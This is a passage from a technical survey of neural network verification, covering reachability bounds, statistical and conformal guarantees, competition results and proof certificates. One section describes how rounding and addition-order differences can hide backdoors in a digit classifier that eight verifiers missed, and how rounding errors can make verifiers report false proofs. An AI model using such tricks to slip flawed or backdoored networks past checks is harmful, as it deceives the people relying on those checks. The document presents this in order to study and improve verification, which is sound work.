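of the true one. The residual acts like a mistake in the rate at which the value changes, so the error grows by at most ε₂ per unit of time. The learned function x − 0.4τ changes at −0.4 instead of −0.5, so its residual is 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 at τ = 2, which is exactly the error.

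This bound grows linearly with time, while the earlier bound for a surrogate's trajectories grew exponentially. The growth is slower because H contains the system's true dynamics, so the error never feeds back into the simulated motion. As with neural abstractions, the result applies only to states whose trajectories stay in the region where the residual bound holds.

Marking a safe state as unsafe can't cause a false proof, so soundness depends only on the error in the other direction. ConDR, by Givens and colleagues, therefore differs from DeepReach in training the network to keep ∂V/∂τ − H below zero by a margin. A further penalty discourages the network from marking every state as unsafe. For example, the function x − 0.6τ has a residual of −0.1 and marks everything within 1.2 metres as unsafe at τ = 2. This region contains the true set without any change of threshold.

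If the residual rises above zero but never above δ, a threshold of δ times the full time horizon is still sound. Givens and colleagues report that, on systems with up to 13 state variables, ConDR labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach and a later variant. They also point out that finitely many samples can only estimate δ, so these results are evidence and not proofs.

### Proving the residual bound

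CARe proves the bound with the same loop as neural abstractions, alternating training with a dReal search for counterexamples. If dReal finds a state and time where the residual exceeds ε₂, Solanki and colleagues resume training with 10% of the samples drawn near that point. If dReal proves that no such point exists, they lower the target by 10% and repeat the process.

The training loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average, since a single bad region loosens the bound everywhere. Solanki and colleagues worked through one case in detail, a double integrator. This is an object with a position and a velocity, and a control input sets its acceleration. The table shows the five rounds and the total error allowed after one unit of time.

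| Round | Allowed error | Training (s) | Checking (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | Certified |
| 2 | 0.27 | – | 22 | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | – | 5,537 | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | – | 237 | Counterexample |

Further training couldn't bring the residual low enough for the last target, so the final bound was 0.243. This is rather loose. The initial set is a circle, and moving the threshold in its formula by 0.243 would increase the radius from 0.71 to 0.86.

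The network had one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, compared with three layers of 512 in DeepReach. Solanki and colleagues note that dReal limits the network's size here too. For networks within that limit, the guarantee applies to the system's actual equations at every state and time in the region, and the theory allows for a worst-case disturbance.

They also suggest using the same formula with a residual bound estimated from samples when that is good enough, but the result is then no longer a proof. Even if the residual is small on 99.9% of states, trajectories that start in those states can pass through the other 0.1%, and the theorem does not bound the resulting error.

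### Learning the answer from simulations

Ordinary supervised learning is possible when simulation can provide the correct answers. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) simulated a system from thousands of starting states, labelled each by whether its trajectory reached an unsafe state within a time limit, and trained classifiers to predict the label. Training on 20,000 states took at most 19 seconds, and a trained classifier classifies a state in about a millisecond, fast enough to monitor a system while it runs.

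They tested three systems: a pendulum balanced on a cart, a two-variable model of a neuron, and a quadcopter with seven variables. The best classifier for each was between 99.82% and 100% accurate. At most 0.07% of the test states were false negatives, meaning unsafe states that the classifier labeled as safe.

That rate is a share of all states, so it can understate how often a network misses unsafe ones. On the pendulum, a ReLU network also had a false-negative rate of 0.07%, but only 12.5% of the test states were unsafe, so it missed about 0.56% of those. The errors cluster at the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a controller most needs a reliable answer. Phan and colleagues could reduce false negatives by retraining on them or lowering the classification threshold, but this increased false alarms.

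This method proves nothing about any particular state. One group of five networks made no mistakes on 10,000 test states for the pendulum, but the 99% confidence interval for its error rate extended to 0.067%. The labels are also limited, because the simulations assume that a starting state determines the whole trajectory, with no disturbance, and check for unsafe states only at discrete time steps.

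### Scoring how close a trajectory comes to a violation

A network can also return a score for a whole trajectory. Suppose the water in a tank must never rise above 8. A natural score is the smallest value of 8 minus the level, so a trajectory with levels 6, 7.5 and 7 scores 0.5. A negative score means a violation. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements that involve time, defines such scores for complicated requirements by combining minimums and maximums.

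Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, use two networks to search for dangerous behaviour in control software. They train one on simulation data to predict how the physical system moves. The other computes the score, and they construct it directly from the formula for the requirement, without training.

They do approximate the minimums and maximums, using

min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2

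and replacing the absolute value with a Bernstein polynomial. Between −1 and 1, the degree-2 polynomial is (1 + x²)/2, which is 0.5 too high at zero. The minimum of two equal numbers would therefore come out 0.25 too low. RampoNN widens the range of scores by a bound on this error, so the approximation doesn't make the result unsound.

The software can take a different path through its code at each step. Their engine controller has four paths and runs for ten steps, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. RampoNN computes a set enclosing the control signals that each path can produce, sends these sets through both networks, and gets a range of scores for many sequences at once. If the whole range is positive, it discards those sequences as safe. A conventional falsification tool then searches the uncertain ones for real violations. Tsujio and colleagues report that this sped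 up the search by as much as 98.27%.

Most of the gain depends on tight enclosures, which come from using Bernstein polynomials as activation functions too. For the engine model, the enclosure for a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons had about 20 times the volume that random sampling covered. (The paper's text gives the excess as 19%, but the listed volumes work out to about 1,900%.) For ReLU networks of the same shape, the ratio was about 18,700.

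RampoNN's verdict of "safe" applies to the real system only if the motion network's error stays within the bound that the tool adds at each step, and Tsujio and colleagues assume that this bound is given. In one test, they used RampoNN to fix an engine controller twice, and it found no violations in the third version. This is good evidence that the fix worked but not proof, because the sequences that remained uncertain were checked by random search.

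### What 1,375 clean samples prove

Random testing can give a different kind of exact guarantee. Suppose we draw N starting states independently from a fixed distribution, simulate each one, and see no violations. If a state drawn from this distribution leads to a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in N simulations is (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p were greater than 1%, this chance would be less than 0.99ᴺ. To make that at most one in a million, we need

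N ≥ ln(10⁻⁶)/ln(0.99) = 13.8155/0.01005 ≈ 1,374.6.

If 1,375 samples contain no violations, the violation probability p is at most 1%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. This confidence level means that if p were above 1%, fewer than one in a million such tests would find no violations.

The number of state variables and the size of the network don't appear in the formula, so the same 1,375 samples are enough for a pendulum or for a network with billions of parameters, as long as we can run it and recognise a violation. Reducing the violation probability to 0.01% takes about 138,000 samples at the same confidence.

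The test can also allow some violations. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use a result from scenario optimization, a method for making decisions that hold for most random cases. If k of the N samples violate the property, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

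where i runs from 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. With k = 0, this becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the rule used above.

Lin and Bansal applied a probabilistic bound to a DeepReach network for three vehicles, with nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 sampled states that the network classified as safe, 731 led to a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the states classified as safe were actually safe. Allowing some violations can be worthwhile because it enlarges the set of usable states. When they accepted a guarantee of 99.974% instead of 99.999%, the volume of usable states rose from 0.56 to 0.81.

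They also used the simulations as training data for supervised learning. They retrained the network to predict how close each simulated trajectory came to a violation, with a heavier penalty for optimistic errors. On a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, the original network produced no usable set with a 99.99% guarantee, while the retrained one produced a set with a volume of 0.19.

The bound assumes that we choose the set before drawing the samples. If we try 1,000 candidate sets on the same samples and keep the best, the chance that its bound is wrong can be up to 1,000 times as large. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶ in their case studies, so with 1,000 candidates the chance would still be at most 10⁻¹³.

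### The conformal quantile rule

Conformal prediction adjusts a learned set so that it covers a chosen share of new samples. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, describe how it works for an estimated reachable set:

1. Choose an error rate α and a score that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it.
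2. Compute the score for K new samples that played no part in the training.
3. Let q be the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Replace the set with all states whose score is at most q.

The next sample then falls inside the new set with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 samples and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. The next sample's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%.

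This argument requires the samples to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of seeing them. This is true of independent samples from one distribution, but generally not of a set that combines samples from before and after a change in the weather.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration samples, and the true coverage varies from set to set. Dietrich and colleagues give its distribution for independent samples. With 99 samples, it typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. To get a high-confidence guarantee for the set we have, we can use more samples or a higher threshold. Taking the largest of 1,375 scores as q guarantees, as before, coverage of at least 99% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶.

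Dietrich and colleagues stress that α must be fixed before counting the violations. Otherwise the guarantee has to hold for every possible count at once, which weakens it. For 1,375 samples with no violations, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. Lin and Bansal derive α from the observed count in their conformal argument. Their final bound is still correct for a set fixed in advance, because counting violations directly on fresh test samples gives the same formula without requiring α to be fixed first.

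### Adversaries and changing conditions

A statistical guarantee limits how often violations occur under the distribution that produced the samples, but an attacker doesn't choose from that distribution. If 1% of starting states are unsafe and the attacker can pick the state, the attack can succeed every time.

When there are many variables, a small share of the volume can also cover a wide range of every variable. In nine dimensions, a box that spans 36% of every variable's range takes up about 0.01% of the volume. A test could support a 99.99% guarantee even if every state in such a box were unsafe.

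Disturbances cause a similar problem, because Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, whereas a random test has to draw disturbances from some distribution. If we sample typical gusts of wind, we learn little about how the vehicle would fare against an opponent who reacts to it. Lin and Bansal simulated no disturbances and left worst-case ones to future work.

A change in conditions is less serious if we can limit its size. If no group of states becomes more than c times as likely as it was in the test, the violation probability rises by a factor of at most c. For example, a 1% bound becomes 20% if some states become up to 20 times as likely. If the system starts to meet states that the test could never have drawn, no such factor exists and the guarantee doesn't cover those states.

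A proof like CARe's is unaffected by either problem, as long as the states and disturbances stay within the sets it covers. But it depends on the equations being right, and so far it has required a tiny network. The statistical test needs no equations, and if we can safely run the real system from random starting states, its result applies to that system, including any behaviour a model would leave out.

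The statistical guarantee is therefore reasonable when nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, the test conditions match those in use, and occasional violations are tolerable. The acceptable violation rate has to reflect how often the system will run. At 1% per run, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is 63%. Showing that violations occur less than once in a billion runs, with the same confidence as before, would take about 14 billion samples with no violations.

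## How can a verified network still violate its property?

The proofs described so far concern a mathematical network that adds and multiplies real numbers exactly. A deployed network runs on hardware that rounds, and the verifier also rounds and can contain bugs. Even with exact arithmetic and no bugs, a network can satisfy the specified property and still fail on inputs that the property leaves out.

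### Rounding can change a sign

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit version can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion, but just above that it can store only every second one. A computer using the standard rounding rule therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³.

The result therefore depends on the order of addition. In an extended version of an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a neuron adds 2⁵³, 1, −2⁵³ and −0.5, whose true sum is 0.5.

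- In that order, the computer loses the 1 immediately. The running total goes from 2⁵³ to 0, and the result is −0.5.
- If the computer adds −2⁵³ before the 1, the running total goes from 0 to 1, and the result is 0.5.

The mathematical network satisfies the property "the output is never negative", but a computer that uses the first order violates it. Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when an output is very close to the limit.

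### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier that rounds a lower bound up, even slightly, can exclude a true output from its enclosure. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit such rounding errors. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network, and built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

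The standard remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the first order above, the verifier would enclose 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ and then 0.5 gives the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, which contains the true sum.

Directed rounding takes extra time on a CPU because the program keeps switching rounding modes. It is also hard to combine with the GPU software that makes verifiers fast. The verifier PyRAT uses directed rounding on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on the library PyTorch, which doesn't support directed rounding.

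*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents a solver called JET that uses directed rounding on both kinds of processor. JET encloses every neuron's value in an interval, tightens the intervals using both the input conditions and the forbidden outputs, and splits the input set when that isn't enough.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine problems from SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks so that the right answers are known. Each tool had five minutes per problem. Many verifiers search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, and Tsao and Talbot switched this search off to test the proof methods alone.

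α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound, wrongly reported two false properties as proved on a CPU and one of them on a GPU. PyRAT's GPU version made the same mistake on both. Its CPU version made no mistakes but finished only one of the nine problems.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause, so an ordinary bug is also possible. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used different settings and could search for counterexamples first.

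JET gave no wrong answers either, but it finished only two problems, both by finding a counterexample. It never reported a property as proved, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well it can prove one.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Careful rounding in the verifier does not account for rounding errors in the deployed network. If the verifier adds the four numbers in the second order, every step is exact, so directed rounding gives 0.5 as both the lower and upper bound. This correctly proves that the true sum is positive, but a device that adds them in the first order outputs −0.5.

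The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. It can also vary from run to run, because parallel processors don't always finish in the same order.

Szász and colleagues used rounding differences to hide backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. One of their detector neurons adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the network's predictions change depending on this result. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

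Other detectors responded to the order in which numbers were added. With the same images and weights, one network running on a CPU with the Flux library was 98.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed the backdoor triggered by precision. All eight also missed the hardest of the three order-based backdoors, although none of the eight environments tested activated it. Four verifiers, including β-CROWN, missed the intermediate order-based backdoor, which one environment did activate. DeepPoly and DeepZ caught it, but the researchers regard this as luck because neither method guarantees detection.

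These attacks require someone to tamper with the network and know something about where it will run. An honestly trained network is also at risk, though less so. Szász and colleagues cite work that produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

One remedy is to fix the deployment environment and have the verifier use the same precision, rounding rule and order of addition. Interval bounds with directed rounding then also cover the deployed outputs. This approach rules out parallel code whose order of addition varies, and any update that changes the arithmetic invalidates the proof. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

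A verifier could also leave a margin that covers the rounding error from every order of addition. The rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The hardest detector adds 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. Its true sum is 512, but a computer that starts with 2⁵³ loses every 1 and gets 0. The margin for this sum is about 1,026, so the enclosure would include 0 and reveal the backdoor. But such margins build up from layer to layer and could make many true properties impossible to prove.

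### How competitions find wrong answers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. The main public check for such mistakes is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs many verifiers on the same problems. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

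The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the violation is real, the other tool was wrong to report the property as proved.

Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other reported a counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the forbidden region by at most 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

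In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had 1 answer marked incorrect. CORA also had 1, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58 and NeuralSAT 94. Agate, an early implementation that its developer describes as unfinished, had 955. The counts of incorrect answers include violations reported without a counterexample, so they don't measure how many false proofs each tool produced.

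This method found no false proofs from the other five tools, but it catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every property in a set of vision transformer problems as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

### Planting counterexamples

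In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known violations. They chose an input within the allowed distance of a correctly classified one and trained the network to misclassify that input. At the same time, they trained it to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier would be unlikely to find the planted input by searching.

The benchmark uses only counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

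Any proof of a property with a planted counterexample is a mistake. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of false proofs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
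| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library computed bounds as if neighbouring windows never overlapped or left gaps, so the bounds were wrong when they did. Comparing the two verifiers might not have exposed the mistake, since they shared it. The developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect its interaction with the optimiser Gurobi.

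Zero errors on this benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not run the vision transformers, where most of the older Marabou's errors occurred. PyRAT also left every problem with a planted counterexample undecided. A benchmark of this kind can reveal bugs only in the features it tests.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can supply evidence for each answer. If it reports a violation, the input that causes the violation is enough. If it reports that the property holds, it can produce a certificate that a much smaller program checks without repeating the search.

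*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) describes certificates for ReLU networks. Each certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem. Each branch ends with a list of weights that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

The absolute-value network from earlier, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), gives a simple example. To prove that y never reaches 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, the certificate starts by supposing that y is at least 1.5, then splits at zero:

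- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Combining this with y ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1 gives 1.5 ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. Combining this with y ≥ 1.5 and x ≥ −1 gives 1.5 ≤ 1 again.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x and that the arithmetic leads to a contradiction in both. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split or the weights. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

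Real verifiers also derive tighter limits on neurons during the search, and each limit needs its own proof. Recording every proof makes certificates extremely large. Isac and colleagues trace which limits the final contradictions depend on and delete the rest. Their best method reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

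Some certificates will remain very large, because the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a method that always produced short certificates would prove that NP equals co-NP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, so such a method may not exist.

The checker needs to be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could have had the same kinds of errors as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove properties of the checker. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier paper on the project, notes that making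 a checker more reliable usually makes it less scalable, so the checker offers several modes that balance the two.

If a check fails, the user gets a warning and can try to prove the failed branch with another solver. A certificate therefore protects against mistakes in the search, including ones that no competitor would notice. The automated checks of bounding rules described earlier cover a verifier's mathematics but not its code. However, if the software misreads the network file, the certificate can be a valid proof about the wrong network. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so the deployed network can still behave differently.

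Few verifiers produce certificates so far. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

### What the input set leaves out

The limit on pixel changes in a robustness proof is convenient for the verifier, but an attacker doesn't have to respect it.

Suppose a network is verified around an image of a white digit on a black background, with brightness from 0 to 1 and an allowed change of 0.1 per pixel. Moving the digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of 1. A person would hardly notice the move, but the new image is far outside the input set, so the proof doesn't cover it. Tsao and Talbot give the example of a stop sign that a network recognises when clean but misreads with a certain pattern of stickers on it.

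Enlarging the allowed pixel change could help close this gap, but networks trained for larger changes tend to be less accurate and harder to prove robust. The 2026 competition included networks trained to be robust on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was correct and robust on 66.04%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.19% and 35.49%. Even 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range, far too little to cover the moved digit.

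A better remedy is to describe the change itself. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. It uses a detailed 3D scan of the room to compute how dark and how bright each pixel can become during the movement, and these limits define the input set.

The movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use, so a proof for this input set covers almost none of the movement that matters. The pixel limits also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, which makes the property harder to prove.

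Verifying text classifiers poses a similar problem. The safeNLP benchmark tests classifiers that could help a chatbot recognise when someone asks whether it is human, or screen requests for medical advice. Variations of a sentence are generated and each is converted into a list of 30 numbers. The classifier is then verified over the smallest box that contains them all. A rewording that was not among the variations may fall outside the box.

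Another benchmark uses a trained generator to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Slant is a more realistic change, but the verification covers only the generator's versions of it, as with the camera surrogates described earlier.

Covering all the inputs is easier when they are physical quantities with known ranges. In the cersyve benchmark, which concerns safety certificates for control systems, the input set includes every state within the system's bounds. But these systems have only two to six state variables, and the proof also depends on the model of how they move.

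The output condition can also be too weak. For an object detector based on YOLO, the competition counts a property as proved if at least one box still identifies the original object after any allowed change to the image. A network could satisfy this condition while also reporting a second object that isn't there. Adding a condition against false detections would fix this omission, but users would still have to find any other missing conditions themselves.

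## How large a network can be verified today?

The largest network in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, has 138 million parameters. That number is a poor guide to what verifiers can do, because some much smaller networks are harder to verify. The computation required depends heavily on the property being proved and how the network was trained.

### Results for networks alone

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related problems. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier. Each problem had its own time limit, with an overall average of 141 seconds. The limit was 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers in safeNLP and averaged 20 minutes for VGGNet16. Most of the 13 verifiers ran on a machine with one 24-gigabyte GPU.

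α,β-CROWN came first and solved about 94% of the problems. Second was Vibecheck, which a two-person team built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known methods such as zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds, and the organisers' checks found no wrong answers from it. PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV came next.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the previous year, when the main track had 16 benchmarks. The table shows how many properties each tool correctly reported as true or false, according to the organisers' checks.

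| Tool | Score in 2025 | Reported true | Reported false | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 12 |

Two of the 2026 benchmarks involve fitted approximations. LinearizeNN approximates the runway controller and its image generator with a different linear model in each region. Verifiers must determine whether the combined network stays within a stated margin of those models, which is the error bound required for a fitted approximation. The network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and verifiers had an average of 15 minutes per problem.

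The other, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a drone controller. It replaces the drone's equations with a small trained ReLU network so that verifiers only have to handle ReLU. A proof therefore covers the real equations only if someone also bounds the error of that network.

### What the scores do not measure

The competition scores each tool relative to the others. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, even if it solved only two of 200 problems. This gives every benchmark equal weight, which is why NNV finished above nnenum in 2025 despite solving about 500 fewer problems. NNV took part in 15 benchmarks and nnenum in 11.

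The 94% figure has the opposite flaw, because it counts every problem equally. Almost a third of the problems in 2026 came from safeNLP, whose classifiers have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

A problem can also count as solved without a proof that the property holds. In 2025, 42% of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved were violations, which are often much easier to establish than proofs. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if none of them violates it, which doesn't prove the property. The organisers counted 1,122 of these answers as correct because they had no counterexamples to refute them. NNV also uses a statistical method for some larger networks.

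The problems aren't a random sample either. Several image benchmarks exclude the images that CROWN could verify easily, so the share solved is lower than it would be on ordinary test images. Developers can also tune their tools for each benchmark, which an ordinary user may not know how to do. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, came ninth, which gives some idea of what such a user could expect.

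### Results for closed loops

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools on 12 benchmarks containing 23 problems. The networks are far smaller than those in VNN-COMP, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

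Of the 23 problems, 21 were settled by at least one tool, 14 with proofs and 7 with violations. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems where the tools differed. All the tools ran on the same hardware.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, tanh controller | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not settled | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | not settled |
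| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | not settled |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

The fourth tool, immrax, has results for only six problems, and it models the controller as updating its output continuously instead of holding it between readings. This modeling choice can change the result. The other three tools proved that the controller for a single pendulum meets its requirement, but immrax found that it fails with continuous updates.

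Eight of the 23 problems concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and they also simplify the original question. For most advisories, the pilot can choose among several accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. The tools analyzed only cases where the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

The tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, and the main change was speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers reworked their Taylor model software.

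### What makes a problem expensive?

When a verifier splits the input set, the number of inputs strongly affects how long verification takes. CROWN-Reach took 0.65 seconds on a single pendulum, which has two state variables, and 67 seconds on a double pendulum, which has four. The two controllers came from the same training method, but CROWN-Reach split the double pendulum's input set into 225 pieces. The double pendulum's more complicated equations probably account for some of the difference in time.

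The quadrotor problem has six uncertain variables, so splitting every range into eight would produce 262,144 pieces. CROWN-Reach split only three ranges into eight and a fourth into two, which still produced 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes.

This is one reason parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The 2025 main track included networks with up to 68 million parameters, but the largest network with more than 1,000 inputs had 7.4 million. One of the biggest networks, with 67 million parameters, had only two inputs, and many of its weights were zero. By contrast, the ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and some of the original attempts to verify them took days.

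Undecided neurons can make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. ReluSplitter, a program behind one of the benchmarks, rewrites networks in this way. Suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 3, so the neuron needs no relaxation. But z also equals

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

which uses two undecided neurons. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation now allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The benchmark's creators gave verifiers three times as long for the rewritten networks as for the originals.

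A larger input set leaves more neurons undecided and loosens their relaxations. JuliaReach couldn't verify the quadrotor when six of its variables started anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. It succeeded in 10 seconds when they started between −0.004 and 0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume. The VGGNet16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing the whole image, so they can be easy or very hard even though they all use the same network of 138 million parameters.

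Errors can build up more over more time steps. In the CartPole problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and updates its output every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA was the only tool to prove anything about CartPole, and it could do so only after every initial range was shrunk to 40% of its original width.

The bounds also get looser as a network gets deeper, but neither competition measures this effect separately. The cruise control network has five layers of 20 neurons, and all four tools verified it in at most 3.2 seconds. The controller in the spacecraft docking problem has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and no tool has solved that problem.

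Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also small. The spacecraft can start at a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is slightly too large will cross the limit immediately. JuliaReach proved the property with initial velocity ranges half as wide, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

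### Training for verifiability

Training a network with verification in mind can make it much easier to verify. The navigation problem has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One had standard training. The other, the robust controller, was trained on small sets of states instead of individual states, with its weights adjusted based on each whole set. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

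Both controllers reached the goal and avoided the obstacle, so this problem shows no loss of performance. Image classifiers do lose accuracy when trained to be provably robust. Standard training on CIFAR-10 can produce networks that classify more than 95% of test images correctly, while the provably robust networks described earlier reached only about 84% or 57%, depending on the allowed change. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, a similar network reached 41%, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was correct and robust on 28% of images for changes of up to 1/255.

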